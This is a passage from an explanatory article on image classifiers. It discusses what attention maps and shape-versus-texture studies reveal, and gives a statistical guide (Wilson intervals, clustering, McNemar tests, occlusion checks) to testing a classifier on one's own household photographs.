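In the first run, full training raised the figure by more than 5 points while the general pattern of attention hardly changed. Two networks can therefore have very similar attention maps but differ considerably in how well they handle shifted pictures. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 82.5% to 88.5%. The choice of measure matters, because Ponnock reports that effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, falls as training continues.

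Ponnock also changed the maps directly by penalising networks whose patches all attended to the same places. The strongest penalty changed this overlap by half the difference between the copied and fine-tuned networks, but changed average robustness by less than a point. With only three runs per setting, the margins of error were between 2.6 and 7.7 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. The networks were small and copied a teacher's maps instead of maps centred on the object, so the study doesn't rule out that training networks to attend to the object could help.

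### Shape, texture or a printed logo

A map centred on an object does not show which part or property of the object the network used. A mug's shape, glazed surface and any printed logo are all in the same place. If two networks each have one feature for handles and another for printed letters, both features might have a value of 4 at the mug's position. In the first network, the handle feature has a Grad-CAM weight of 0.5 and the letter feature a weight of 0, and in the second the weights are reversed. Both maps show 2 at that position, although the second network would lose this evidence on a plain white mug.

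An attention map fine enough to separate a handle from a logo still could not separate an object's shape from its texture, because both cover the same area. Researchers have to change one of them to find out which a classifier relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly labelled that picture a cat, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to label it an elephant. Training on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings made the networks rely more on shape.

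*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture* (Burgert et al., 2025) disputes this interpretation. When cues in a picture conflict, the one a network follows doesn't show how much it needs either. A network might label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, yet still recognise ordinary cats well when the texture of their fur is removed. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and that newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence.

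The two results are compatible if networks recognise small parts well but rely less on how the parts fit together. Filling a cat's outline with elephant skin keeps the cat's overall shape but replaces much of the local detail. A network could then recognise the mug from a curved handle or a piece of rim, even if the whole object looked wrong. A map highlighting the mug would be the same whether the network had used the handle, the glaze or the complete shape.

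### Reading a map together with the answer

A classifier's answer can be right or wrong, and the attention map for that answer can highlight the object or the background. The table gives the strongest conclusion that each combination supports.

| Answer | Highlighted area | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Object | The network may have recognised the object, but it may have used only a logo or a texture |
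| Right | Background | The network may rely on the scene, if the map is accurate |
| Wrong | Object | The network may have misread the object, for instance because of its pose, or given it a related name |
| Wrong | Background | The scene may have misled the network, or it may have named something else in the picture |

The first combination is less reassuring than it looks, given the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found to highlight a feature whether or not the network used it. Imagine a method that highlights the object in 90% of pictures where the network relied on it, and in 60% of those where it didn't. If the two cases are equally common, the chance that the network relied on a highlighted object is

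0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

so the map raises the probability only from 50% to 60%.

When a classifier labels a photograph correctly but its attention map highlights the background, the classifier may be using a spurious feature, like the water around the drakes. Alternatively, the map may be so coarse that the highlighting extends past the edge of a small object, or it may contain the bright spots that Darcet and colleagues found in empty areas of transformers' maps. Swapping backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these causes.

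Comparing the Grad-CAM maps for the wrong and right labels helps explain a classifier's mistake. If a classifier labels a photo of a mug on a bathroom floor "toilet seat", the map for that label might highlight a toilet at the edge of the picture, and the map for "coffee mug" might highlight the mug. If so, the classifier may have detected both objects and given the toilet a higher score. If covering the toilet while keeping the mug the same size makes "coffee mug" the top answer, the toilet probably caused the mistake.

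## What a small test on one's own photographs can show

Published accuracy figures are based on photographs of other people's belongings and homes. Anyone with a phone and a downloaded classifier can measure its accuracy on their own, and about 60 photographs are enough for a rough estimate.

New photographs have an advantage over public test sets because a model can't have trained on pictures that were never put online. Kisel and colleagues report that 797 of ImageNet's validation pictures are also in its training set, always under a different label. A network that had memorised them would therefore get them wrong, and leaving them out of the test raised one ImageNet-trained network's accuracy from 85.6% to 86.5%. The training pictures may still show the same objects as a home photograph, since a mass-produced mug probably appears in many pictures online.

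### Choosing the objects and the acceptable labels

Each object needs an ImageNet class, which rules out the toothbrush. Umbrellas, teapots, corkscrews and bananas are easy choices. Other classes overlap so much that luck partly decides whether an answer counts as right. Kisel and colleagues found 151 such classes and sorted them into 48 groups. A version of OpenCLIP was right on 73.5% of validation pictures from these classes and 86.6% of the rest. Of the training pictures in the "laptop" class, it labelled 36% "laptop" and 45% "notebook".

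A tester can avoid these classes or decide beforehand which labels to accept:

| Object | Labels to accept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | "coffee mug", "cup" | The names overlap in ordinary use |
| Laptop | "laptop", "notebook" | The two classes show the same thing |
| Bathtub | "bathtub", "tub" | Every bathtub is a tub |
| Clock with hands, on a wall | "wall clock", "analog clock" | Both are true, but "digital clock" isn't |

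In SNAP, Kotseruba and Tsotsos accepted either of two names for cups, and did the same for laptops. Sometimes one label can replace another but not the reverse. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) accepts "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant", but not "African elephant" for one labelled "tusker", because that picture might show a boar. Likewise, "bathtub" would be wrong for a wooden vat.

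Matching names by computer saves time but makes mistakes. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) counts an answer as correct if the object's name is among the words of the predicted label, so "wall clock" is correct for a clock. It acknowledges that this overestimates accuracy. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) first paired two sets of classes by name, which put hot dogs under "dog", and then corrected the error by hand. For 60 household objects, it is easy enough to write the whole list by hand.

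The list also needs a rule for answers such as "toilet seat" that correctly name something else in the picture. The tester can handle these by keeping two scores, one for naming the chosen object and one for naming anything in the picture.

### Taking the photographs

The order of the steps matters:

1. Write down the objects, the acceptable labels and the number of photographs.
2. Decide where each object goes. Photographing it where it usually stands tests ordinary use. Drawing the room and viewpoint by lot, as Barbu and colleagues did for ObjectNet, tests a wider range.
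3. Take all the photographs before running the classifier on any of them.
4. Keep every photograph, including the blurred ones.
5. Run the classifier once, with the preprocessing its developers supply.

Retaking the photographs a classifier gets wrong can greatly inflate its score. If a classifier has a 65% chance of being right on each photograph and the tester retakes every failure once, the final score will be about 1 − 0.35², or 88%, provided the second attempt is independent of the first. Retaking failures also violates the assumption behind the error calculations below, that the pictures were chosen independently of the classifier's answers. Recht and colleagues could treat random sampling error separately in ImageNetV2 because they collected its pictures independently of the classifiers.

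Preprocessing includes the input size, the crop and the scaling of the pixel values, and it differs between models. A preprocessing mistake can look like a failure of recognition. For example, many phones store an upright photograph sideways with a tag that records how to rotate it, and some image-loading programs ignore the tag, so the classifier receives the photograph sideways. Results on photographs cropped to the object by hand need a separate score.

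It helps to try the set-up first on a few ordinary web pictures of the same kinds of object. If the classifier gets most of them wrong, the likely cause is the preprocessing or the label list.

### How uncertain 39 out of 60 is

If a tester photographs 60 different objects once each and the classifier gets 39 right, its score is 65%. Another 60 objects of the same kinds would probably give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the 65% might be. If the tester repeated the test many times with new objects and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

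For a share p of n pictures, the Wilson interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. Putting in p = 0.65 and n = 60 gives (0.682 ± 0.125) / 1.064, or about 52% to 76%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 53% to 77%, which is close to Wilson's interval here. The two formulas differ much more when the score is near 0 or 100%. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 right, the familiar formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no error were possible, while Wilson's gives 84% to 100%.

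Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested formulas for confidence intervals on simulated results. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the usual formula, based on the central limit theorem, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one. They studied language models, but the arithmetic of right and wrong answers is the same for photographs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson's interval for tests with 15 to 100 items and advises against the bootstrap, which resamples the test's own results. His software gives no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

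Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many photographed objects, so narrowing it from roughly 12 percentage points either side to 6 would take 240.

### Why ten pictures of one mug don't count as ten

Few homes have 240 suitable objects, and photographing each one several times does not fully make up for the shortage. If the classifier fails on a mug because of its odd handle, it will probably fail on the next picture of that mug too.

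A standard formula estimates how many independent pictures a set is worth. With m pictures of each object, and a correlation ρ between the classifier's results on two pictures of the same object,

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 60 photographs show six objects ten times each, and ρ, the correlation between results for the same object, is 0.5. The effective sample size is then 60 / 5.5, or about 11. If the classifier gets 65% right, Wilson's interval runs from about 36% to 86%, compared with 52% to 76% for 60 independent photographs. If ρ were 1, the 60 photographs would give only as much information as six independent ones.

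Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which several questions concern the same passage of text. Intervals that ignored the grouping were unreliable, and the usual correction for it was also unreliable when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked well at every dataset size they tried. Using one photograph per object avoids the problem without extra mathematics.

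### The same objects in bright and dim light

To find out whether dim light lowers accuracy, a tester can photograph each object twice, with the phone on a stand and the object in the same place, and change only the lighting. Differences between objects then don't affect the comparison, because a mug with an odd handle has the same handle in both pictures. If the phone sets its own exposure, the dim pictures will also have more noise, so the test measures the combined effect of dim light and the camera's response to it.

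In another invented example, a tester does this with 40 objects:

| | Right in dim light | Wrong in dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Right in bright light | 20 | 9 |
| Wrong in bright light | 2 | 9 |

The classifier gets 29 of 40 objects right in bright light (72.5%) and 22 in dim light (55%), a drop of 17.5 points. The result is the same in both pictures for 29 objects, so these don't help show which light is better. Of the other 11, the classifier gets 9 right only in bright light and 2 right only in dim light.

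McNemar's test asks how often a split at least this uneven would happen if the light made no difference. Each of the 11 objects would then be like a coin toss. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences, of which 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 have at most two heads. Doubling this, to include splits in the other direction, gives

p = 2 × 67 / 2,048 ≈ 0.065

A drop of 17.5 points isn't statistically significant at the common threshold of 0.05, but dim light may still reduce accuracy. Even if the true drop were that large, a test with 40 objects would have only a roughly even chance of detecting it.

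The exact test is also too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test would report a difference where there was none. At a threshold of 5%, the exact version's rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split:

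mid-p = 134 / 2,048 − 55 / 2,048 ≈ 0.039

In 9,595 scenarios, the false alarm rate of the mid-p McNemar test never exceeded 5%. Arawjo also recommends this test, but the exact version is still in use. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) applies the exact version whenever fewer than 25 pairs disagree.

The two versions give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05 for the same 80 photographs, so a tester has to choose one before seeing the results. An interval for the size of the drop is more useful than either. For this, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price method, which adds one to each of the two counts (9 and 2) and two to the number of pairs before calculating the interval. In the example, it gives a drop of between about 1 and 33 points, so dim light might hardly affect this classifier, or it might stop it recognising about a third of the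 objects.

The same table can compare two classifiers on one set of photographs, as *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains. The rows and columns then stand for the two models instead of the two kinds of light.

### Checking an attention map by covering and by moving

If the classifier labels the bathroom picture "coffee mug" and its Grad-CAM map highlights the mug, a simple check is to cover the highlighted region with a grey patch and run the classifier again. Any patch can lower the score, so the check also includes a run with a patch of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture.

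A single comparison patch could land somewhere unusual, so it is better to use 19, placed at random. If the highlighted position were no more important than a random one, covering it would cause the largest of the 20 drops in score only one time in 20. Suppose the raw score for "coffee mug" is 9.0 in the original picture, 5.0 with the highlighted region covered, and between 7.6 and 8.9 with the random patches. The highlighted region then clearly matters to the score. Repeating the check with a blurred patch instead of a grey one would show whether the result depends on what fills the patch.

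At home there is also a way to remove the mug without leaving a hole in the picture: pick it up and photograph the empty floor. Doing the same on a kitchen table gives four photographs, shown here with invented raw scores for "coffee mug":

| | Bathroom floor | Kitchen table |
|---|---|---|
| With the mug | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Without the mug | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The mug raises the score by 4.0 on the floor and by 4.5 on the table, so the classifier responds to the mug. But the kitchen scene raises the score by 2.5 even without a mug.

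The label depends only on differences between the classes' scores, so the tester should also record the highest-scoring incorrect class, such as "toilet seat". Light and distance need to stay the same in both rooms. Four photographs of one mug provide evidence only about that mug, but repeating the set with 15 or 20 objects would show whether the pattern is common.

### Which conclusions the results allow

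If the tester picked the 60 objects in the first example at random from the suitable things in the home, the classifier probably recognises between half and three quarters of such objects there when they are photographed with the same phone. If the tester chose favourite or awkward objects, this interval does not describe the rest of the home.

A small test doesn't measure accuracy across the owner's whole photo library, which also contains people, pets and toothbrushes. That requires a random sample of existing photographs, with a separate count of those that show no object from an ImageNet class.

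A score of 65% also isn't directly comparable to a published ImageNet accuracy of, say, 80%, because the 15-point difference could come from the choice of objects or the more lenient labels as well as from the photographs.

One person's test pictures are all taken with the same phone, under the same lamps and on the same bathroom floor, so taking more of them doesn't show how much homes differ. Ten people photographing 20 objects each would learn more about that than one person photographing 200.

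Some conclusions need very little data. If only the lighting differs between two photographs of an object and the classifier's answer changes, then lighting can change its answer for that object. Estimating how often this happens takes a larger sample.

The results apply only to the model version tested, but one can reuse the photographs to test others. This works only if the photographs stay private, so running the classifier on one's own computer is safer than uploading them to a service that might keep them for training.
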